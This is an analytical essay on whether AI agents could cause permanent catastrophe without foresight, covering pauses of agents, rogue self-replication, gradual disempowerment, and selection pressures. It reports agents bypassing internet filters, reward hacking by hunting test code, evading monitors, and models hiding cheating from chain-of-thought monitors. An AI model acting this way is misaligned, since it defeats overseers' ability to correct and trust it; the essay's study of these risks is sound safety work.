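A brake that suspends the agent is much harder to get around by reacting to it, because a suspended agent can't look for another route. It works best if it runs outside any machine the agent can control, for example at the company that supplies the model. Even then, other agents may notice the interruption and continue the work. The Hugging Face attackers started saving notes after their machines reset, so agents that often meet a brake could learn to prepare for it.

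People also have to decide when a paused session should continue. If users of OpenAI's long-running model let paused sessions continue without reviewing them, the monitor will do little more than add a short delay. At the software company, people approved about half of all changes without comment both before and after the surge, so this habit can occur without an emergency.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

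A developer can also stop its agents itself, without waiting for an automatic limit. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 18 August it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. This training, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, was meant to prepare the company's latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold for longer, until 28 August. The company began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later.

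A second pause came after an agent in training bypassed a filter on internet addresses on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

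On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was allowed to do. A company that delays a product loses sales and may lose its lead, so it has a reason to keep pauses short. The safety work also uses computing power that could go to new models. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that improving alignment now used a "low double-digit percentage" of OpenAI's total.

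Outside testers can also pause their testing. After a mistake connected a test to the internet, an OpenAI model broke into a real website that had the same name as the test's fictional target. The testing company, Irregular, then paused its evaluations, according to OpenAI.

These pauses are good evidence that developers can stop agents they run themselves, at least while the agents haven't prepared for it. They took days or weeks to arrange, which would have been far too slow against a worm. Still, a broad pause came five days after the September incident, which is quick compared with the 83 days OpenAI took to report the Medicare breach. The pauses mostly affected OpenAI's own training and testing. Suspending agents that thousands of customers rely on would be harder, and no developer can switch off a model that other people have downloaded and run on their own machines.

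## Could the damage become permanent without anyone planning it?

News of the intrusion into the Medicare portal took 83 days to reach the people responsible for the portal, but a delay like that is catastrophic only if people can't recover once they find out. Four things could prevent recovery. Agents might do lethal or irreparable harm before anyone reacts. People might rely on the agents so heavily that switching them off would do too much damage. Agents might earn enough to pay for their own computing, so that no owner could stop them by cutting off the money. Or people might gradually lose their influence over society through many decisions that each seem reasonable. Anyone describing these scenarios could easily assume, without noticing, that the agents plan ahead.

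### Harm before anyone reacts

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a November 2025 article on security writer Bruce Schneier's website, describes a fictional disaster in July 2028. The story helps show how the steps might fit together, but it is not evidence of how likely they are.

A minor bug takes down a company that manages traffic for many large internet services. The services' agents start servers at other cloud companies. Agents at those companies suspect the surge is a cyberattack, so they lock out new customers and slow down existing ones. Firms that own servers switch to them, and the extra demand for electricity leads the power companies' agents to impose rolling blackouts. Millions of self-driving cars pull over, trapping ambulances and fire engines. Meanwhile, small investors' trading agents chase the unusual price movements. Hundreds of people die and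 stock markets lose trillions of dollars before a shutdown of all markets and a huge effort by IT teams restore some order.

Almost everything here is reactive. The first agents meet a block and find another route, and the cloud companies' agents respond to traffic that is already arriving. The trading agents predict prices, but not attempts to stop them. It was a person who foresaw outages and set up the backup arrangements.

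The story also ends in recovery for the survivors, and its hundreds of deaths are not mass death as meant here. For the outcome to be catastrophic, the blackouts would probably have to last much longer. Rolling blackouts ration electricity and leave the equipment intact. If the agents had instead wrecked large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace, whole regions might have lost pumped water, refrigeration and most hospital care for months. But the agents would also have to control or bypass the grid's protective relays, which disconnect a line when the current gets too high. A single failure at a laboratory holding a lethal virus might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and Yudkowsky's argument about a first critical try concerns this kind of case.

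Spare transformers, staff who can run the grid by hand and relays that no agent can reach would all help people recover. Noticing the problem early would also help, but may be hard. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that agents with the same weakness can all make the same mistake at once, with high confidence, which looks like agreement to a human operator. By contrast, the 2028 story has many kinds of agents, each doing what its owner wanted. None of them is faulty, so there may be no common cause to fix. Closing the markets works in the story because people don't need to know the cause to do it. The article suggests that AI companies test how different models interact, and that every agent might carry an identifier so that responders can tell whose it is.

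### Services that people can't afford to switch off

Suppose a country's hospitals use agents to order medicines, and a fault in the agents wastes $1 million a day. Switching them off would cost $50 million a day until people could take over the ordering. If that took 30 days, the total would be $1.5 billion, which the country would recover in about four years (1,500 days) by ending the waste. Now suppose the hospitals have let their experienced buyers go, and rebuilding the purchasing staff would take 300 days. The total would rise to $15 billion and take about 41 years to recover. Switching the agents off would cost ten times as much, even though neither the agents nor the fault had changed.

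*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this loss of skill could happen. Once people expect machines to take over a task, firms have less reason to train anyone for it and individuals have less reason to learn it, so the decline can start before the machines can do the task well. Competition adds to the decline, because a company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't.

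People may also defend the agents. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) imagines a bloc of workers, suppliers and investors who resist any attempt to limit AI because their livelihoods depend on it. They would supply foresight that the agents lack, by lobbying against an off switch before anyone builds it. This is a bit like the Morris worm, whose author could anticipate administrators even though the worm couldn't. Such a case would still be consistent with the idea that reactive agents are enough, because no agent would have anticipated anything, but people would have contributed a good deal to the catastrophe.

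Dependence by itself makes correction difficult but not impossible. Jedlička gives railway gauges as an example of lock-in, where an early choice becomes hard to reverse. Yet the United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War, and a single standard later replaced them. Hospitals could similarly replace their ordering agents one at a time while the service kept running, if there were time and the new agents didn't share the old fault. The damage could be irrecoverable if the fault were killing people quickly, switching the agents off would kill as many, and nobody had kept an alternative.

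The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes something like this in *What failure looks like* (2019). He imagines that society eventually couldn't recover if many automated systems failed together. During a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, a few systems fail and make the shock worse. This pushes more systems into conditions unlike their training, and they fail too. He thinks people would stay vulnerable without a large and possibly very expensive effort to rely less on the machines. They may also get little warning, since a society that is good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one.

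The cascade can happen without foresight, but it needs foresight to become permanent. Christiano's story includes systems that seek influence by making themselves useful and looking harmless, then stop behaving well once society can no longer recover. He thinks this differs from an ordinary accident mainly because these powerful systems remain afterwards and people probably can't get rid of them. Without them, the catastrophe might still kill millions, but the survivors could rebuild unopposed.

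### Agents that pay for their own computing

Agents might also survive a shutdown attempt if they had no owner and paid their own bills. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), an early analysis of this scenario, begins with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaving its developer's control because somebody publishes or steals them or the model copies itself out. Agents using those weights earn money, for instance through scams, and spend it on computers to run more copies. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale, and expected the agents to be hard to shut down if they spread across many hidden groups of computers.

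Suppose an agent earns $40 a day from small programming jobs and rents a machine for $30 a day. It saves $10 a day, so if a new copy costs $100 to set up, it can afford one every ten days. If every copy does the same, one agent becomes about a thousand in 100 days. But the copies would compete for the same jobs. If that pushed their daily earnings below $30 each, they couldn't pay the rent and would start losing machines. Investigators could therefore shrink the population without finding any of the agents, by cutting its income by a little over a quarter.

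Even a routine act such as paying rent can involve foresight. An agent that pays on Monday because it expects the provider to cut it off on Tuesday otherwise has predicted an interruption and prevented it, which meets the strict definition of anticipatory prevention. A population of purely reactive agents would need another way to keep the rent paid, such as an automatic payment that a former owner had set up.

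An agent may make copies only to get more computing power for a hard task, much as the sales agent started helpers when it was stuck. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* gives this explanation for why an agent might start an unauthorised group inside an AI company. Developers reward models for solving problems by whatever means they find, or at least for convincing people that they have, and extra computing power helps.

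Researchers have measured some of the skills involved since 2024. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) split replication into 20 groups of tasks, such as renting cloud machines, copying weights and earning money. In 15 of the groups, the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running, but they have improved a great deal since then, so those failures offer little reassurance now. METR found in 2026 that agents couldn't sustain a rogue deployment against a determined shutdown, but that finding concerns agents inside AI companies, where one organisation controls all the machines.

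Agents that do useful work cheaply might survive openly because their customers want them to. Kulveit and colleagues mention the possibility that some AI systems will effectively own themselves. But if authorities are determined to remove the agents, visible ones are vulnerable. An agent whose account is closed loses its deposit and its current job, and a reactive agent has no spare account ready. To survive serious opposition, the agents would have to be hard to find, which seems to require foresight.

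### Survivors that never tried to hide

AI agents can become hard to remove without trying to. Suppose a thousand copies are running, and each new copy rents servers from the same company as the agent that started it. Companies that act on complaints host 990 of them, and a company that ignores complaints hosts the other ten. When authorities complain, the responsive companies shut down the 990. If the remaining ten keep doubling every ten days, there will be a thousand again after about 66 days, all at the company that ignores complaints. Further complaints would remove none of them, even though no agent chose that company for safety.

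Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in much the same way. A drug kills the bacteria it works on and spares the few that happen to carry a protective gene. The survivors multiply, and bacteria can also pass such genes to one another. When doctors switch to another drug, the process starts again. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that careless dosing could make bacteria resistant, but about 80 years later people still haven't ended the problem. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (Murray et al., 2022) estimated that resistance directly caused about 1.27 million deaths in 2019.

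Over decades, a toll like that arguably amounts to mass death, and bacteria have no foresight. Resistance is therefore the best evidence that a process without foresight can keep pace with intelligent, well-funded opposition. It is less clear whether resistance shows that such a process can cause irrecoverable damage, because vaccines and clean water prevent infections whether or not the bacteria are resistant, and doctors can often find another drug that works.

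Medicine also suggests a remedy, which is to use several measures at once. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs together because a bacterium that survives one is unlikely to survive them all. If one agent in 100 would escape each of three independent measures, only one in a million would escape all three together. Using the measures months apart would give the survivors of each one time to multiply before the next.

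The comparison depends on copies differing from one another and passing those differences on. Slammer's copies didn't do this, but language-model agents could, because they can pass on notes, accounts and working methods, as the agents at OpenAI did through Artifactory.

### Machines that build copies of themselves

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described an extreme case of replication without foresight. He imagined a machine that builds things molecule by molecule and could copy itself in a thousand seconds, with each copy then doing the same. Ten hours is enough time for 36 doublings, which would turn one machine into about 69 billion. At that rate, the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Drexler noted that they would run out of raw materials long before then. But machines able to live on ordinary matter might consume much of the living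 world first, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". The damage would be irrecoverable even if the machines had no idea that people existed.

Drexler later came to think that nobody needed to run this risk. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he describes a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix, which found that manufacturing would be simpler and more efficient with systems that don't replicate themselves. An engineer who wanted cheap products would then have no reason to build a machine that could replicate out of control, so an accident would be avoidable, though somebody might still build such a machine on purpose. Drexler also complained that fear of grey goo had distracted people from more serious issues.

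Even replicating machines can be designed with safeguards, and Freitas and Merkle recommend two in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). With a "broadcast architecture", the machines get their instructions from outside and stop when the signal stops. With a "vitamin architecture", they need an ingredient that they can't make and that isn't found in places they might escape to.

Agents that depend on their developer's servers already have the first safeguard, but agents that run on downloaded weights don't. They still need processors, which they can't make themselves, but they can rent them. Phoenix and Drexler's reassurance is also weaker for agents. It assumes that engineers have no use for self-copying machines, but companies want agents that can start other agents.

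### Losing influence a little at a time

In another part of Christiano's article, machines get better and better at whatever people can measure, and society drifts towards those goals without any dramatic event. His example is getting Bob to vote for Alice. One way is to try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Another is to build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for an action that will sway him. Only the second method requires predicting what a person will do. Neither helps Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote, because that is much harder to measure.

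Suppose a police force tells its AI agents to reduce complaints. They try ten changes, find that complaints fall most when the complaint form gets longer, and keep the longer form. The force now knows less about its own failures, even though the agents didn't foresee an inspection or try to conceal anything. Christiano expects people to notice problems like this for a while and choose better measures, but he thinks this will eventually become too hard for them and they will hand the job over to more trial and error. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really will be getting richer.

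The machines in his story need not be simple. A summary of the debate over the article has the heading *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*. Capable systems would presumably also use predictive models of Bob, because those work better.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have influence largely because others need them. In the United States, workers have received around 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI does this work instead, governments and companies have less reason to care what people want. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to respond less to their citizens.

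People might stay rich but lose any say in what happens, or they might no longer be able to afford food and energy. Either outcome would be a catastrophe as defined here if it lasted.

Kulveit and colleagues consider a government response in which the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This relieves poverty but turns the economic problem into a political one, because citizens now depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes.

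The process doesn't require any AI to seek power, or even to disobey. That makes it a good example of a possible catastrophe without machine foresight, but it also means that reactive persistence doesn't drive it. Persistent agents would matter more when people tried to reverse course. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to look for ways round any rule that costs them a lot, and agents told to maximise profit could do this much faster, moving to the nearest option that each new rule didn't cover.

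Foresight could also matter if people revolted. The paper suggests that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect, which would be anticipatory prevention, though on a government's behalf. Foresight may not be necessary, because automated soldiers could also put down a revolt after it began. One reader of Christiano's article similarly complained that its wording hides the end of such stories, where machines control military force that people can't defeat.

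### Could every company's AI do its job and people still lose?

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) tells stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. In the best-known one, companies hand more and more decisions to AI and trade mostly with other automated companies. At first, each board meets regularly to check that its AI chief executive is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to go ahead without them. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this. The companies keep expanding production until they have used up or ruined things that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

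Critics of the story asked why an AI that served its shareholders well would let them run out of oxygen, when it could explain the situation to the board or use a tiny share of its vast resources to keep people alive. They suspected that the AI systems in the story were simply misaligned, in which case the story doesn't describe a new danger.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that small shortfalls add up. In the earlier arithmetic, a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per decision makes some mistake practically certain over a million decisions. But that is only about 100 errors, and a company that found and reversed most of them could carry on quite safely. Critch's stronger point is that the boards have given up the meetings where they would have found the errors, and that no company can afford to bring those meetings back alone.

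According to Kulveit and colleagues, Critch later estimated a 50 percent chance of human extinction through a gradual loss of control. This is a personal judgement, and much more pessimistic than Carlsmith's.

### A storm with somebody behind it

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes permanent collapse. In her scenario, set in 2040, fake images and propaganda have ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices have become easy targets for hackers. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, countries are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts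 grow into wars. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, develops a related idea, in which harms such as disinformation and concentrated wealth make one another worse.

Kasirzadeh calls the cyberattack "orchestrated", so somebody or something planned it. The other harms she describes include deliberate manipulation and terrorism. The scenario doesn't require a superintelligence, but as written it does require foresight, at least from people. An accidental cascade like the one in the 2028 story could replace the attack without changing much else, since the hypothesis requires only a large enough shock.

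It is harder to show that the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived and recovered. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that disruption can spread fast, but it is weak evidence that a global shock would be irreversible, because the same connections carried vaccines and money, and most economies recovered within a few years.

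### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička objects mainly that the feedback loops described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit's group only make things worse. People in these scenarios watch their own decline without organising against it, which he finds implausible. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data and a writers' strike that won attention for rules on AI use. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to handle AI so differently that a single worldwide outcome is unlikely.

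This is a good objection to treating the decline as inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the decline and coordinate to stop it. They answer that pressure on each part of society spreads to the others, which barely addresses organised opposition. But Jedlička's examples are less encouraging than his argument. He concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and threshing machines are still in use. Differences between countries may not help much either if the countries that hold back fall behind those that don't, as both Christiano and Kulveit's group expect.

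The timing of resistance probably matters more than its strength. A strike puts pressure on an employer who needs the strikers, and a tax revolt puts pressure on a government that needs the money. Both would become less effective each year if AI took over more of the work. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want to track AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, so that people can see their position weakening while they can still act. They also propose mandatory human oversight for critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue. However, they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and they say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

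## Can agents be capable enough to cause a catastrophe and still lack foresight?

Several routes to permanent damage depended on foresight after all, for instance when agents paid their rent early so that a provider wouldn't cut them off. There may be a general reason for this, which is probably the hardest objection to a purely reactive catastrophe. An agent that can't predict its human overseers is probably too weak to defeat them once they respond seriously. But if it can get around every obstacle they create, it will learn that people create the obstacles and begin to predict what they will do.

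Suppose ability were a single number. Let *D* be the ability an agent needs to defeat a serious response, and *F* the ability at which it begins to foresee interference. A purely reactive catastrophe requires an agent whose ability is at least *D* but less than *F*. According to the objection, *F* is lower than *D* or only slightly higher, so few or no agents meet both conditions.

There are three main replies. Many fast agents might together do what no single agent could. An agent might be excellent at software but poor at predicting people, so a single number can't describe its abilities. Or selection might produce the behaviour we would expect from foresight, though no agent has any.

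### How much ability does a catastrophe take?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, lists seven abilities that could help AI systems escape human control. Five concern people or oversight: deceiving others, inferring what they believe, persuading them, evading monitoring, and using information about the system's own situation, such as whether it is being tested. The other two are acting autonomously despite obstacles and making copies of itself.

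This gives the objection only partial support. The list comes from a discussion that covers systems that actively undermine oversight and leaves out cases where people lose control by relying on AI too much. It also defines each ability by what a system does, regardless of how the system produces that behavior. By that definition, an agent that kills a monitoring program while clearing its hung commands has evaded oversight without predicting anything.

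How capable an agent must be to cause a catastrophe also depends on what people let it do. For example, an agent with permission to open a dam's gates doesn't need the ability to break into the dam's control system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of the setting that affect the risk: how critical the systems are, what resources the agent can reach, and what permissions it has.

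In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) think many of the most severe risks probably require difficult reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. But they call it an open question whether the most serious harms do, and they expect some dangerous actions to need little reasoning as people trust AI with more important tasks. So people can lower *D* by giving the same agents more permissions.

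### Would a capable agent have to foresee?

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that people could do little to contain a highly intelligent agent pursuing selfish goals, because it "could anticipate our strategies and counteract them". An agent might learn to do this from experience. Suppose the sales agent keeps losing routes an hour after the administrator reads her morning report. An agent good at finding patterns should notice the timing, and knowing why one route closed would help it choose the next.

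When one route is blocked, today's agents often just try another. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from MIRI, describes how they escalate when cheating on a test. Agents that can't find leaked answers on the web may look for the test's source code on GitHub. If developers restrict GitHub, agents look for a workaround, then for copies on other sites. However, they also reason explicitly about how to fool the program that grades them, so they already combine this persistence with some modelling of their overseers.

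An agent that can predict interference may not bother to. The July agents could reason in detail about a scorer, but seldom thought about the people who might stop them. The UK's AI Security Institute concludes that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not just on its capability. The studies Rogero collects disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Two found that they generally do, each with one company's models as an exception, and a third found the opposite.

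A very capable agent could remain reactive if nothing in its task or training gave it a reason to look further ahead, much as Carlsmith's conditions for power-seeking require a system to care about later outcomes. A reactive catastrophe is therefore possible even above *F*, but it would probably become less likely during a long struggle. A serious response involves many refusals, and each gives the agents more evidence that people are trying to stop them. A reactive catastrophe would therefore have to happen quickly or meet little human resistance.

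### Can numbers and speed replace ability?

In the earlier arithmetic, each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a breach. If each attempt also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off an alarm, 10,000 attempts would cause one breach and ten alarms on average. One agent making 100 attempts a day would spread those alarms over 100 days. Ten thousand such agents would make the same number of attempts in under 15 minutes. The agents in the larger group are no stealthier or more skilled, but people would have almost no time to act on the same ten warnings.

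Making many attempts can make up for some lack of ability when an agent can tell immediately whether an attempt has worked. An agent guessing a password, for example, can fail a thousand times and still get in with one correct guess.

Predicting people is different because a group has to decide which prediction to trust before it knows which is right. Hendrycks cites Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes, to argue that groups often judge better than individuals. The theorem assumes that members judge independently and are right more often than not. If each of three agents has a 60 percent chance of predicting correctly whether an administrator will cut off their access, the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. But if each has only a 40 percent chance, voting lowers their accuracy to 35.2 percent.

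Having many agents also makes little difference if they all use one account that people can suspend. This reply therefore works best for harm that agents can do before anyone responds. It may also work where people depend on the agents too heavily to stop them, but then the number of agents only partly explains why people don't stop them.

### Could an agent be good at software and bad at people?

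METR found that agents were weaker at stealth and modelling adversaries than at engineering, which suggests that their abilities are already uneven. A plausible reason is that a test can score an agent's program within seconds, while nobody can score its prediction of how a government would respond to a rogue AI next year in time to use the score in training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that AI systems may lack good habits of thought for work that is hard to check, because they get too little feedback on it.

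Automated graders are an exception because agents constantly get feedback from them during training. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave OpenAI's o3 information about what people wanted and what a grader would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training went on. We might therefore expect agents to become good at software and at predicting graders while remaining worse at long contests with people, a pattern the July agents fit.

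Relying on the gap to last would be risky. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people believe and how they react. The agent that invented supporters to pressure a software maintainer already had some idea of what might persuade that person. Companies also want agents that can negotiate, sell and manage projects, and training for those jobs would make agents better at judging how people will react.

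Uneven ability thus makes a capable reactive agent more plausible for now. It doesn't explain how that agent would defeat a serious response, because the people responding would be better than the agent at planning ahead.

### Can selection do the work of foresight?

Hendrycks argues that natural selection can act on AI systems as well as living things. He takes its three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires intention, as antibiotic resistance shows. Hendrycks writes that AIs likewise "need not intend to maximize their fitness" to act as though they did.

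Reactive persistence could supply the variation. Suppose a company's sales agents try many ways around refusals and record the ones that work in a shared file. Administrators block the ones they notice, but the others stay in the file, and new agents learn from them. After a few months, the file might look like the work of somebody who had studied the administrators' habits, although no agent had thought about those habits.

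Suppose the file begins with 9,900 conspicuous routes and 100 inconspicuous ones, and each month administrators close 90 percent of the conspicuous routes and 10 percent of the others.

| Months | Conspicuous routes | Inconspicuous routes | Inconspicuous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 | 990 | 90 | 8% |
| 2 | 99 | 81 | 45% |
| 3 | 10 | 73 | 88% |

People have closed more than 99 percent of the routes, so this is mostly a success. But the remaining routes are much harder to find, and agents that once used the closed ones may now crowd into them.

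The behavioural selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris proposed in December 2025, applies similar reasoning to training. It asks which ways of thinking lead an AI to act so that training keeps them. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three prominent answers:

- A fitness-seeker wants a high score, or wants to be the system that people end up using.
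- A schemer wants to be used because that will give it long-term power for some other purpose.
- A kludge is a collection of narrower aims and habits that happened to score well, such as flattering the user.

Three versions of the sales agent could behave identically in training. If training rewards the agent for delivering reports, one version might look in the backup because it wants the reward. Another might do so because it hopes to gain the company's trust and later take control of its accounts. A third might have acquired the habit of trying backups. Only the second needs a long-term plan, and developers can't identify it from the reports. The versions would behave differently in a new situation, such as a chance to disable the company's monitoring without being caught.

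Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect something other than scheming, which is that a schemer has to connect each task to its long-term purpose, and this extra reasoning may fade if it never improves behaviour in training. An agent can also act as though it wants something without working out how to get it each time. Both points support the reactive view, since an agent could keep an effective habit without the foresight that would explain it.

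But selection can also favour real foresight. Redwood Research warns that developers who keep removing the misaligned systems they notice may be left with ones that are harder to notice, including schemers. Developers could instead stop training against the warning signs and refuse to use visibly misaligned systems, but they might then lose the race to a competitor. The behavioural selection model also leaves out how an AI's motives might change as it reflects on them, though its follow-up says this may be the dominant influence.

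### Training a model to stop admitting that it cheats

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when training punishes visible signs of cheating. They used OpenAI models that write out their reasoning before acting. During training on programming tasks, the models sometimes cheated on the tests that checked their code. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were going to cheat, so an automated monitor could catch it by reading the reasoning.

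The researchers then made the monitor's judgement part of the reward. According to Rogero's summary of the result, this can lead models to keep cheating while disguising the written reasoning that the monitor relied on to detect it.

Selection is enough to explain the concealment. Training penalizes cheating that the model discloses and gives full reward when the model doesn't disclose it, so undisclosed cheating is reinforced. This can happen without the model learning that somebody is reading, but the model might also learn that, and the concealment alone can't show whether it did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that concealment can arise without foresight, but not that it did in this case.

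The effect may occur even without a direct penalty. Korbak and colleagues point out that developers may read a model's reasoning to find weaknesses in its training tasks and then fix them. If developers repeat this over many training runs, the remaining cheats will tend to be those that never showed up in the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues call this "evolutionary pressure", and it is close to what the administrators did to the shared file.

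Other researchers doubt that developers have to lose this source of evidence. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) argues that hiding under pressure "need not be inevitable", and proposes rewarding a model when its reasoning carries more information about its final output. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee better monitoring of any particular kind of misbehaviour. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several other ways that reasoning could become less useful to monitors, including badly chosen rewards and models that reason without words, and these would remain even if developers fixed the problem Baker's group found.

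### Where selection falls short

Selection can prepare agents only for interference similar to what has already happened. If administrators have closed individual routes every month for a year, the shared file will be full of routes that survive such closures. But it won't prepare the agents for the day administrators suspend every account at once, unless some agent happens to have a route that still works. An agent with foresight could read about the planned suspension and prepare before it happens.

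A response that people have never used may therefore be especially effective against agents shaped by selection. People lose this advantage if they introduce it gradually. For example, suspending a tenth of the accounts each month would let agents on the remaining accounts record which methods survived.

Selection also hides the route an agent takes more than the damage it does. Administrators might not notice an agent reading an old backup, but residents would notice if their city's water stopped. Concealment could contribute to a catastrophe only if the harm stayed small or obscure until it was too late to stop, or happened so fast that noticing it made no difference.

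### Does a group foresee what its members don't?

Hendrycks expects AI systems to form groups much larger than people can manage, organised in ways that may be too complex for people to follow. A group could have foresight that no member has. Suppose one sales agent records every time the shared drive refuses access. A second turns the record into a calendar of expected refusals but does nothing about them. A third has a standing instruction to copy the company's files the day before each date on the calendar, and doesn't know what the dates mean.

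Together the agents predict an interruption and act beforehand because of the prediction. This meets the definition of anticipatory prevention, so the case supports the foresight view, even though no single agent both predicts and acts and the group's foresight is in a calendar.

The shared file of surviving routes, by contrast, doesn't mention administrators or future refusals, and agents use a route only because it worked before. If those agents caused a catastrophe, it would show that foresight wasn't necessary. The agents' shared channel in July 2026 contained both kinds of material, because agents passed on methods that worked and also logged resets to predict the next one.

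Agents in a group may not want the same thing. Redwood Research notes that if each agent cares only about its own score, one would readily report another for a reward. But a more ambitious goal could arise in a single agent and spread to the others through shared memory. If such a goal arises in one run in a million, and 10,000 agents each complete one run a day, the chance of it arising at least once within 100 days is about 63 percent.

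That is a problem for the reply about numbers. A larger group can do more damage, but it is also more likely to contain an agent that starts to anticipate people and teaches the rest. Adding agents may therefore lower both thresholds, *F* as well as *D*.

### How could an observer tell?

An agent's written reasoning can offer evidence of foresight, since current models have to put their reasoning for hard tasks into words. But Korbak and colleagues point out that a model might write its reasoning in a form that people can't read, and the reasoning behind a simple precaution might not be written down at all.

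*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used everyday stories to find a pattern in models' internal activity that corresponds to a task going badly. In three models, the pattern grew stronger as failures accumulated, and on difficult or impossible programming tasks it rose in the steps before the model cheated. Weakening the pattern moderately made one model, Qwen, cheat less, but weakening it further made Qwen treat failed tests as passed.

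This pattern looks like a trigger for reactive cheating, because it depends on failures that have already happened. But in another model, GPT-OSS, the pattern did not differ between runs that cheated and runs that failed without cheating. The pattern also can't show whether a model that has started cheating goes on to anticipate a monitor.

The most direct test is again to vary the warning signs, this time for a kind of interference that neither the agents nor their predecessors have encountered. In a simulated company, researchers could tell one group of agents, but not another, that an administrator will suspend all accounts on Friday. They could also expose both groups to a familiar check, such as the monthly closing of conspicuous routes.

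| What drives the agents | Before the new suspension | When facing the familiar check |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Neither group prepares | Agents look for another route after a closure |
| Selection | Neither group prepares specifically for it | Agents already use routes that survive, with or without a warning |
| Foresight | The warned group prepares and the other doesn't | Agents prepare when they have reason to expect a closure |

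Researchers could check whether the foresight belongs to the group by repeating the test without the shared file and giving every agent the warning separately. If the preparations disappear, they depended on what the agents stored and did together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now regularly recognise tests, so researchers would need to make the company convincing. An agent that suspects Friday's suspension is fictional has little reason to prepare for it.
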